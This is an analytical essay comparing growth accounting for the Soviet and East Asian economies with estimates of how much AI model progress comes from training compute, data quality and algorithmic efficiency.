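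Allen tested the plan by simulating the Soviet economy from 1928 to 1939, again with shares of 7% and 23%. The actual non-agricultural capital stock grew from 136 billion rubles in 1928 to 345 billion in 1939. In a simulation with the 7% share, where firms hired only workers whose output covered their wages, it reached 163 billion. Raising the share to 23% brought it to 259 billion. Also giving firms output targets and enough credit to meet them, so that they hired people who would otherwise have been unemployed, brought it to 318 billion. Forcing peasants into collective farms added only another 26 billion. In the simulations, the higher share also raised consumption per head by 1940, as Fel'dman had predicted.

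The supply of spare workers eventually ran out. The share of first-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1% in 1960 to 4.9% in 1970 and 12.2% in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan reported that 10% to 12% of new capital stood unused for lack of workers.

Allen then put Weitzman's estimates and the actual Soviet investment rates into a simple growth model. The model reproduced the fast growth and the slowdown, and its estimate of output per head in 1989 was within 10% of the actual figure. This shows that a low elasticity could have caused the slowdown, though Allen himself thinks it didn't.

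### Disputes over the low elasticity

The best-known support for Weitzman came 25 years later. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, after allowing for each country's investment in capital and schooling. Heavy investment could not fully explain this, because Japan and South Korea had also raised their capital faster than their output. Easterly and Fischer concluded that the difference was the low Soviet elasticity. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that they estimated it at 0.37, with TFP growing about 1.1% a year in every decade from the 1950s to the 1980s.

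Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in this work. Easterly and Fischer gave each decade its own rate of technical progress, but their formula made the level of technology jump whenever the rate changed. Suppose technology improves 3% a year for ten years and then 1% a year. After ten years it should be about 35% above its starting level and still rising slowly. But the formula applies the new rate to all the years since the start, so the level drops to about 12% above the starting level. Soviet output had no such jumps, so the formula could fit the data only if the rates were nearly equal. The steady TFP growth was at least partly a result of this mistake.

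In the corrected figures Saul gives, the elasticity rises to 0.75, and technical progress falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to 1.35%, 0.61% and then −0.14% in the 1980s. The margins of error also become much wider. According to Simon's summary in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare thought the data showed technical progress slowing but gave almost no information about the elasticity.

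Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism. They changed their model so that technical progress could slow smoothly, and again found a low elasticity, but this time also a steep decline in TFP growth. In Saul's own replication, the elasticity depended heavily on the data, rising from 0.37 to 0.69 when another organisation's series for output and labour replaced the CIA's.

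If central planning itself made it hard to replace workers with machines, other planned economies should have had the same problem. Robert Whitesell tested this in 1985 and, according to the blog Nintil, found elasticities of around 1 in Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Yugoslavia. Only the Soviet Union differed. He suggested that smaller countries were easier to plan, or that their dependence on trade forced them to adapt. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, let the elasticity vary over time and found that in the Soviet Union it was below 1 and falling quickly.

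Allen objects that 0.4 is too low to be believable when estimates for Japan and other rich market economies are 1 or more. That argument was stronger in 2001 than it is now. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, combined the published estimates and found that the large ones partly reflect publication bias, the tendency of researchers to report some results more readily than others. Correcting for this and for weaknesses in method gave an elasticity of about 0.3, which, if correct, means the Soviet figure of 0.4 was ordinary.

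Other countries probably avoided the same slowdown because they kept finding ways to make each worker more productive, which has the same effect in the CES function as adding workers and so keeps capital useful. Ofer makes the related point that the return on Soviet capital could fall because research failed to supply labour-saving machines and factories kept building workplaces they had nobody to fill. Diminishing returns and weak innovation would then be two parts of one explanation.

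### Wasted investment

Allen proposes that Soviet leaders made terrible investments after 1970. When a country spends heavily on projects that yield little, its measured capital rises but its output hardly does. An economist who fits a production function to those figures will find a low elasticity, even if sensible investment would have raised output.

His main comparison is with Japan. In 1950, output per head was $2,834 in the Soviet Union and $1,873 in Japan, in 1991 dollars. Both countries then invested more and more, and by 1989 the investment rate was 35% in the Soviet Union and 38% in Japan. Output per head that year was $7,078 in the Soviet Union and $17,757 in Japan.

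Comparing Soviet industries with each other gives better evidence, because they shared the same country and planning system. From 1975 to 1985, TFP rose 41% in gas and 12% in chemicals, but fell 24% in coal, 21% in oil and 12% in iron and steel. A national shortage of workers would not obviously hit coal so much harder than gas. The coal industry increased its capital by 62% and its workforce by a quarter, but produced only 4% more.

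Allen gives two reasons for the bad results. One was a decision to modernise old plants instead of building new ones. According to Gosplan's own studies, adding steelmaking capacity at an old site cost 55% more than at a new one. Modernisation didn't save labour either. Plants in the Russian republic that received money for reconstruction in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%.

The other reason was that cheap minerals were running out. Miners had to remove 5 tons of rock for each ton of commercial iron ore in 1977 and 8 tons in 1982. As older fields ran down, the state moved coal, oil and gas production into Siberia at enormous cost, and energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28% in 1975 to 39% in 1985. The Soviet Union insisted on producing its own raw materials, while Japan bought them wherever they were cheapest.

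Mineral depletion is a kind of diminishing return, because the fixed supply of accessible ore limited what the other inputs could produce. Allen argues that the government could have avoided much of the problem by importing materials or using less energy. The production function did not make the waste inevitable, and no forecaster could have predicted it from the accounts of the 1950s.

### Defence and innovation

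The Cold War may also have slowed growth. According to the CIA estimates Allen cites, Soviet defence spending rose from 12% of output in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s. Allen thinks the lost investment alone mattered little, since putting the whole increase into capital would have raised the investment rate only from 36% to 40%. He thinks the arms race did more damage by taking engineers and scientists away from civilian work. If the arms race caused the whole fall in TFP growth, it explains more than half of the slowdown, and without it the economy would have grown 4% a year in the early 1980s instead of 2%.

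That is an upper limit, and other estimates are much lower. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defence spending contributed modestly to the slowdown. In the Sovmod model, cutting the growth of defence spending from 4.5% a year to zero raised economic growth by only 0.12 percentage points, though Ofer suspects that the model's assumptions largely determined the result. The Soviet government halved the growth of defence spending in the mid-1970s, but the economy kept slowing.

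Most specialists on the Soviet economy blamed weak incentives to innovate. A factory manager earned bonuses by meeting output targets. Installing a new process interrupted production and put the bonus at risk, and if the process worked, planners might raise the next target. Competitors could not take his customers, so he lost little by keeping the old process. Research institutes were separate from the factories and often designed things the factories could not use.

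Steelmaking shows the effect. In 1970 the Soviet Union, the United States and Italy made similar shares of their steel by continuous casting, then a new method. By 1987 the share had risen about fourfold in the Soviet Union, more than fourteenfold in the United States and over twentyfold in Italy, according to figures Nintil takes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai.

Allen objects that Soviet incentives were much the same before and after 1970, so they can't explain why TFP growth stopped when it did. He also points to industries such as cement, where engineers experimented a good deal. The timing is a real difficulty, but a less serious one if the work the economy had to do changed while the incentives stayed the same.

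Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that a centralised system can expand a familiar method well, because planners know what to order and can measure whether they got it. It does badly at finding new methods, which takes many separate attempts and local knowledge that planners lack. Frey contrasts Zelenograd, the city where the Soviet state concentrated its microelectronics industry, with Silicon Valley, where engineers could leave one firm and start another. On this view, the same institutions that built steel mills quickly in the 1930s held the country back once growth depended on computers.

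Soviet weapons research is a partial exception. Ofer reports that the military developed advanced technology under central direction, but it got first choice of the best people and materials, and secrecy kept most of its inventions out of civilian factories. The state could evidently innovate in a few fields it chose in advance, at the expense of the others.

Frey applies the argument to AI, warning that making language models bigger perfects a known method and that breakthroughs will need wider experimentation. As evidence, he says that models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract visual puzzles. He adds that program search, in which software tries many small programs until one fits the examples, passed 20%. Those scores were already out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model had scored over 75% on the original version of the test in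 December 2024. But OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length, so its success came from a newer method as well as from scale.

Unlike Soviet ministries, leading AI developers also compete with one another. Frey worries that this competition could weaken. He points to contracts that stop employees from joining rivals, lobbying by established firms, and Nvidia's share of the specialised chips used to train models, which he puts at about 92%.

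## East Asia and China: predictions of a slowdown that went wrong

In 1994 Krugman argued that East Asia's booming economies had raised output mainly by raising inputs, as the Soviet Union had in the 1950s, and that their growth would slow for the same reason. His forecast is a better test of growth accounting than the Soviet case because he published it before anyone knew the outcome.

### Singapore's one-time changes

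Singapore was his most extreme example. From 1966 to 1990 its output grew 8.5% a year and its output per person 6.6%. Over the same period the employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. In 1966 more than half of workers had no formal schooling, but by 1990 two-thirds had finished secondary school.

None of these changes could happen twice. The employed share could not double again, and Krugman thought an investment share of 70% would be ridiculous. The employed share rose from 27% to 51% in 24 years, or about 2.6% a year. If it had stayed constant, output per person would have grown 4.0% a year instead of 6.6%. The effect of investment is harder to judge, because a country that keeps investing 40% of its output still adds capital every year.

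Krugman concluded that Singapore was unlikely to grow as fast as before, but he gave no rate or date. He expected East Asia to keep outgrowing the West for at least another decade, though more slowly than before. He also wrote that by 2010, forecasts of Asian supremacy might look almost as silly as the old forecasts about Soviet industry. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, took him to mean that these economies could not catch up with the West and overtake it. Krugman was less definite, but his comparison with the Soviet Union invited that reading.

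### Young's accounts

Much of the evidence came from the economist Alwyn Young, whose *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994) calculated growth accounts for Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. He sorted workers by sex, age and education and weighted each group's hours by its pay, so an hour from a well-paid graduate counted for more than one from an unschooled labourer. He divided capital into five kinds, such as machinery and residential buildings, and estimated the stock of each by adding up past investment and deducting depreciation.

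Even counting workers was difficult. Singapore's labour force survey for 1989 counted 1.28 million workers, 51% of whom had completed secondary education. The census a year later counted 1.54 million, 66% of whom had done so. Young therefore used only census years.

The table gives his results in percent per year from 1966 to 1990 (to 1991 for Hong Kong). The figures for Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

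| | Output | Capital | Labour | Labour's weight | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 0.47 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 2.4 |

In Singapore, capital contributed 6.1 percentage points of growth (0.53 × 11.5) and labour 2.7, which together slightly exceed total growth. Taiwan's figure for total factor productivity growth is overstated because its statisticians assumed that public employees became more productive every year. Without that assumption, Young put it at 1.9%.

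Young concluded that productivity in the four economies had grown at rates well within the range of other countries. Krugman went further, writing that there was "startlingly little evidence of improvements in efficiency" in any of them. That is fair for Singapore but hard to reconcile with productivity growth in Hong Kong and Taiwan. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro 1998) lists productivity growth estimates of between 0.3% and 1.4% a year for the main rich countries from 1973 to 1989. Krugman also cited a study by Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau, who could not reject the hypothesis that the four economies had made no technical progress, though this does not show that they had made none.

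There was also a sign in the accounts that two of the four, Korea and Taiwan, were unlike the Soviet Union. Soviet TFP growth had fallen to zero after 1970. In Korea it rose from about 1% a year in the 1970s to 2.5% in the 1980s, and in Taiwan, after a correction for the public sector, it rose from 1.5% to 2.5%. Krugman's article doesn't mention these increases.

### Productivity measured from wages and returns

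The main challenge to Young's figures came from Chang-Tai Hsieh, who measured productivity from prices instead of quantities. Barro shows why the two methods should agree. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, so

Y = R × K + w × H

where R is what a unit of capital earns in a year and w is the wage. Growth in output must then equal the growth of capital, labour, R and w, each weighted by its share of income. Moving capital and labour to the other side gives

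TFP growth = (capital share × growth of R) + (labour share × growth of w)

The left side is the usual residual. If neither workers nor owners of capital have been earning more per unit of input, the economy can't have been getting more output from each unit. This follows from bookkeeping, without assumptions about the production function or competition, so if the two methods disagree, some of the data must be inconsistent.

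Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, found that the price method gave TFP growth for Singapore more than 2 percentage points a year higher than the quantity method. The difference was about 1 point for Taiwan, and the two methods gave similar results for Korea and Hong Kong. Fernald and Neiman (2011) explained the gap for Singapore, using figures for roughly 1970 to 1990.

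| Singapore, % a year | Wages | Return on capital | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Young's accounts | 1.8 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Measured by Hsieh | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Both rows use the formula with a labour share of 0.52. Most of the gap comes from the return on capital. Young's figures imply that this return fell by about 45% in twenty years, as expected when a country adds machines without improving its methods. Hsieh found no such fall, on average, in bank lending rates, company earnings relative to share prices, and profits relative to shareholders' funds.

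Hsieh blamed the national accounts, which he thought had greatly overstated the growth of the capital stock. His numbers imply that the stock grew about 7.5% a year instead of 10.9%, assuming that capital's total income was measured correctly and its return rose slightly. Over twenty years, the stock would have multiplied by 4.5 instead of nearly 9.

Young replied in 1998, when Hsieh's work was circulating as a draft. In *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs*, he argued that Hsieh had made errors of calculation and method, and that Hsieh's own data, once these were corrected, gave results not far from the original ones. He added that other evidence also showed the return on capital falling. Fernald and Neiman report that Young also criticized Hsieh for ignoring important tax benefits and using rates of return that did not apply to all firms.

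Fernald and Neiman built their explanation on those two points. Singapore's government gave some industries cheap capital, low taxes and protection from competitors. Fernald and Neiman classed manufacturing, finance, utilities and transport, which made up 59% of output, as favoured. Favoured firms paid about 9% a year to use a unit of capital, while other firms paid 13%. Hsieh's rates of return mostly described the other firms and missed the favoured firms' monopoly profits, which were shrinking relative to capital. Tax changes, the shift of capital to favoured firms and the shrinking profits together explain 2.8 points of the 3.4-point gap between the two estimates of the return on capital.

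Fernald and Neiman then estimated technology growth in each group. It was 1.5% a year in the ordinary industries and −1.3% in the favoured ones, even though output in the favoured ones grew almost 10% a year. The average for the whole economy was −0.2%, and it stayed between −0.2% and 0.2% under other reasonable assumptions. Young's figure for Singapore therefore holds up against the strongest challenge to it. It is less clear why technology declined in the favoured industries. They suggest that protected firms may have expanded beyond their efficient size, or that the country moved into new industries too fast to learn how to run the previous ones well.

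### Investment that follows from better technology

Even correct growth accounting can mislead people about causes. When methods improve, capital earns more, so firms buy more of it. Economists then attribute part of the resulting growth to capital, though firms would not have made that investment without the new methods.

Barro gives an example in which researchers invent new kinds of equipment. Suppose the number of kinds rises 1% and firms buy as much of each kind as before. Output and the total amount of equipment both rise 1%. With a capital weight of 0.38, growth accounting attributes 0.38 percentage points of the output growth to capital and only 0.62 to technology, although the inventions caused all of the growth.

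The production function from the first section lets us judge how much this could matter in East Asia. If a country invests a constant share of its output and TFP grows steadily, output per unit of labour eventually grows at the TFP growth rate divided by labour's weight. The table applies this to Young's figures.

| % a year | Growth of output per unit of labour | Growth that TFP would eventually produce |
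|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Singapore | 2.8 | none |
| South Korea | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Taiwan | 4.5 | 3.4 |

By this estimate, better technology could explain about 90% of the growth in Hong Kong, three-quarters in Taiwan and 60% in Korea. It suits Hong Kong best, because the investment share there really was roughly constant. The share rose several-fold in Korea and roughly doubled in Taiwan from the early 1950s, so some of their investment probably had other causes, such as higher saving. The dispute over Singapore mattered so much because Young's account leaves no technical progress that could have attracted the capital, while with Hsieh's TFP estimate, technology could explain all the growth.

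If people invested because they had decided to save more, growth fades once saving stops rising. If they invested because methods kept improving, growth can last as long as the improvement does. A forecaster needs to know which explanation is true, but the growth accounts look much the same in both cases.

### Growth after 1994

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 was the first apparent confirmation of Krugman's argument. Foreign lenders withdrew their money from much of the region, and Korean output fell by about 5% in 1998. *Notes on Krugman's Article on Myth of Asian Miracle* (1998) called it an illusion that the crisis had proved him right about diminishing returns. The recovery supports that view, because Korean output grew about 11% in 1999 and a slump caused by too much capital would not have ended so fast.

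Singapore's growth did slow over a longer period, as Krugman had predicted, averaging about 6% a year from 1995 to 2010 and a little under 4% from 2011 to 2024. But Singapore still became richer than Taiwan and Korea, even though its TFP record was worse than theirs. International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, adjusted for price differences between countries, put Singapore's output per person at about 1.75 times the American level, compared with about 95% of that level for Taiwan and a little under 75% for Korea.

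Output per person overstates Singaporeans' living standards because it includes the profits of foreign companies, which already accounted for nearly half the country's investment by 1990. Even after a large deduction for those profits, Singapore's outcome was nothing like the Soviet Union's.

One reason may be that Singapore had more to gain from inputs. Krugman thought its economy had always been relatively efficient but had lacked capital and educated workers. Singapore also invested about twice as large a share of its output as the United States did, which in the standard growth model is enough to overtake a leader that is only somewhat more efficient. On this view, inputs alone could bring it close to the American level or past it. But economists disagree about how efficient Singapore was. Fernald and Neiman mention a comparison of 25 countries that ranked it last for its level of technology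 in 1990.

Trade is another possible explanation. A small country that trades freely can put off diminishing returns to capital by moving into industries that use a lot of machinery, such as chemicals, and selling the products abroad. According to a theory by Jaume Ventura, which Fernald and Neiman discuss, returns then fall only when the whole world accumulates more capital. Fernald and Neiman found that capital's share of costs had risen in three of the four economies, as the theory predicts. The Soviet Union could not put off diminishing returns this way because it insisted on making so much for itself.

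### China in 2010

Krugman was less sure about China. He distrusted its statistics, since official figures for foreign investment had turned out to be as much as six times too high. Estimates of China's efficiency gains also depended on the starting year. Efficiency had improved dramatically since 1978, when market reforms began, but only modestly since 1964, before the Cultural Revolution, and inputs supplied most of the growth over that longer period. He guessed that part of the recent improvement was a one-time recovery from Mao's later years and that the rest would last.

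He then projected the size of China's economy in 2010 at two growth rates. Both projections started from a World Bank estimate that it was about 40% as large as the American economy, and both assumed American growth of 2.5% a year. If China grew 10% a year, its economy would be a third larger than America's. At 7%, which he considered more realistic, it would be 82% as large.

Official Chinese figures show average growth of about 10% a year from 1994 to 2010, while the American economy grew about 2.7% a year. Growth therefore matched the case he considered unrealistic. By 2010 the Chinese economy was about 1.6 times as large as it would have been with 7% growth.

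The ratio was much closer to his slower case because the starting figure was wrong. Statisticians compare the real size of two economies by comparing their prices, and China first took part in the main international price survey in 2005. The results, published in late 2007, showed that Chinese prices were higher than the World Bank had assumed, which cut the estimated size of China's economy by about 40%. A survey for 2011 raised the estimate, and later ones have moved it back down. Chinese output in 2010 was between about 70% and 81% of American output, depending on the survey. Working back from 2010 at the actual growth rates gives the starting ratio in the last row.

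| | Ratio at the start | Chinese growth | Ratio in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krugman's faster case | 40% | 10% | 133% |
| Krugman's slower case | 40% | 7% | 82% |
| Outcome | 21% to 25% | about 10% | 70% to 81% |

Two large errors almost cancelled, so anyone who checked only the ratio would think the 7% forecast a success, even though it underestimated growth by 3 percentage points a year for 17 years. Optimists who extended the 10% trend from the same starting point would have been right about growth, but would have expected China to overtake around 2006. By these price comparisons, it did so between about 2014 and 2017.

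### The date of China's overtaking

Most current forecasts use market exchange rates, which make China's economy look smaller because many things cost less there. The United States is still ahead on that measure, and forecasters have moved the date when they expect China to overtake it both earlier and later. In 2003 Goldman Sachs expected this to happen around 2040. By 2007 its estimate was about 2027, and in 2022 it was about 2035. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, forecast 2028 in its 2020 report, 2030 a year later and 2036 the year after that. In 2023 Bloomberg Economics moved its date from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s, and thought China might then fall behind again.

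At market exchange rates, China's output was about three-quarters of America's in 2021 but only about 64% in 2024. China's real growth was faster throughout, at about 5% in 2024, but American prices had risen much more and the yuan had weakened against the dollar. A forecaster using market exchange rates therefore has to predict inflation and currencies as well as growth. Even with both held fixed, the date when China would catch up is very uncertain. Starting from 64%, China would need about 15 years if it grew 5% a year and the United States 2%, but about 31 years if the rates were 4% and 2.5%.

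Krugman had warned of this kind of slowdown, but China's growth fell from 10% to 5% only after 2010, more than 15 years later. The limits also proved flexible. He had called an investment share of 40% amazingly high by any standard, and China's passed 45% around 2010. Growth accounting correctly identified inputs that could not keep rising at the same rate, as it might for an AI developer whose spending on compute has jumped. It gave little indication of when growth would slow or by how much, because both depended on future gains in efficiency and on how quickly the return on capital would fall.

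## How much of AI progress comes from compute, data and algorithms

The dispute over Singapore was about how much of its growth came from inputs. The equivalent question for AI is how much of the improvement in models comes from training compute. Researchers usually call the rest algorithmic progress. They measure it by subtraction, as economists measure TFP, so it includes any improvement that training compute doesn't explain, not just better algorithms.

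### Fitting performance to compute and date

Researchers start with a list of models and record how well each one performs, how much compute its developer used to train it and when it came out. They then fit a formula to the list. In its simplest form it is

score = m × ln C + g × t + constant

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. The number m is the gain from more compute, and g is the yearly gain when compute stays the same. If t rises by one year, ln C has to fall by g/m to keep the score constant. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(g/m) each year, and this factor is the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

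The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They measured how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of text counts for more in a later model. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

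Compute and date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho later conceded that the formula had assumed all developers had equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill had pointed out that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, or only about 12% a year.

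Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale, an approach Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated m from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe, so the differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The average value of m was 0.168. After subtracting the effect of compute, they found that the leading models' scores rose by 0.297 units a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is 5.9, their central estimate is that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

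The result depends on m, much as estimates of Soviet TFP depended on the weight economists gave to capital. With m at 0.20, from the Llama 2 models, estimated efficiency grew fourfold a year, but with m at 0.12, from the Llama 3.1 models, it grew twentyfold a year. Each family had only four models, and the full uncertainty range runs from no progress to fiftyfold growth a year.

### Faster estimates for existing levels of capability

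MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. For each of twelve levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level. A weighted average of the levels gave a factor of 57, which the author rounded to 60.

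The lines are fitted to very few models. In the full post, results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the highest comes from six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25.

One critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had driven the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could easily beat them. The author reran the analysis without both models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the claim but still considered the method too sensitive to arbitrary choices. The sample also leaves out most closed models, because their developers don't publish compute figures, and developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Many of the later models also reason at length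 before answering, which uses inference compute that these figures exclude.

Even a perfect sample would not measure progress at the frontier, because once a large model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its answers and know that the capability is achievable. The 16-fold and 60-fold figures therefore probably overstate how fast leading developers improve their own methods. Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess there, which includes later stages of training, was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

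To measure model performance, Merali timed more than 500 people on tasks from their own occupations, which they did either unaided or with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8%, and ten times the training compute cut it by about 6%. Compute grew roughly sixfold a year in this sample, so it accounts for 4.8 points of an 8.3-point yearly improvement. Merali reports the split as 56% from compute and 44% from algorithms, though the paper also gives 58% and 42%, which match the rounded figures. The part not explained by compute is equivalent to efficiency growing about fourfold a year. This evidence is weak because the estimated effect of compute was not statistically significant. If compute had no effect, chance would still produce a result this large about 31% of the time.

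### Working out the shares

If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 27-fold. As in growth accounting, taking logarithms gives each part a share:

compute's share = ln(compute growth) / [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

In this case, compute's share is 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.79), or 46%. The table keeps compute growth at 4.5-fold a year and varies the efficiency estimate.

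| Efficiency growth a year | Source of the estimate | Effective compute growth a year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 12-fold | 60% |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 27-fold | 46% |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 72-fold | 35% |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 270-fold | 27% |

The second row is consistent with the capability scores it is based on. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year, of which 0.30 came from better efficiency and the other 0.25, or 46%, from compute. But the estimate of efficiency progress ranges from none to fiftyfold, so compute's share could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, guesses that algorithms supply about 60% or 80% of progress, and that compute and spending on data supply the rest.

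Compute's share is the proportion of growth that would disappear if compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same pace. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer that stopped enlarging its training runs would still see its effective compute grow sixfold a year. Forecasters can use the share this way only if efficiency gains do not depend on growing inputs.

### Efficiency gains that need more compute

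Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, gives reason to doubt the large estimates. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI notes that the two models' designs don't look different enough for that.

The 2024 estimate implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Replacing an old design with a modern one that included all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate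 gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. Even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. They compared the LSTM, an older network that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, with the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which can refer directly to any earlier token. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute.

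Suppose that, as compute C increases, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to 1/C^p with the old method and 1/C^q with the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's, so it is proportional to C^(q/p − 1). The gain from the same invention is therefore constant if q equals p and grows with compute if q is larger.

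The second gain of this kind came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, showed that developers should increase parameters and training text at the same rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests the mistake lasted so long partly because it did little harm until training runs became very large.

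Extending their results to typical 2023 training runs of about 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the following gains. The shares are in logs.

| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correct balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

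At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. So most of what the 2024 estimate treated as steady invention could have come from two changes that became more valuable as developers bought more compute.

The measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a developer keeps using one modern Transformer design and trains it with 4.1 times more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything new. Compared with a simpler Transformer, the same design stays about twice as efficient throughout. The 63% growth comes from the added compute, so a forecast that assumed it would continue after compute stopped growing would be wrong.

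In AI, growth accounting can credit algorithms with gains that developers would not have achieved without more compute. This is the reverse of the problem Barro described, in which the method credits capital with growth that depended on new inventions. In both cases, the two causes work together, so their contributions can't be split into separate shares that add up to the total. If half of the efficiency gain depended on rising compute and compute stopped rising, growth would fall by 73% instead of 46% under the sixfold estimate of efficiency gains, and by 80% instead of 60% under the 2.7-fold estimate.

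Nobody knows whether the estimate of half is right. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. To reach 2023 conditions, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves across several further tenfold increases in compute, and a modest error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would greatly change the total. They also tuned the LSTM less thoroughly than the field has tuned Transformers, which may exaggerate the difference between the two.

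Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that algorithmic gains grow with scale but thinks this distorts AI companies' own estimates very little, because he guesses that companies compare new methods with those they used a few months or a year earlier. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have grown 3.3-fold. Testing the new methods at the original scale would have shown a 2.5-fold gain. On a log scale, about a quarter of the apparent gain came from the larger training run.

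His argument works well against a comparison with ten-year-old LSTMs, where a decade of compute growth has inflated the gain. But it depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle it. Some evidence for his view comes from Epoch AI, which reported that capabilities had recently kept improving for a year with little growth in training compute. Better data could explain that improvement, but old inventions becoming more valuable at larger scales cannot.

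### Better data in the residual

Young weighted each hour of work by its pay, but scaling laws count a token of spam the same as a token from a textbook. If a developer replaces poor text with the same amount of good text, the model improves while measured compute stays the same, so the whole improvement is counted in the residual. For this reason, Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling the residual "algorithmic progress" misleads forecasters.

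In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small models to compare the gains from better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe (the model design and training method) and a published collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations of training compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

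The gains overlapped here as well. The separate gains from the text and the recipe multiply to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency grew only about 15-fold over six years. That is 1.57-fold a year, well below the 2024 estimate of 2.7-fold a year. Patel and Han think their models were too small to show many of the gains that appear at larger scales.

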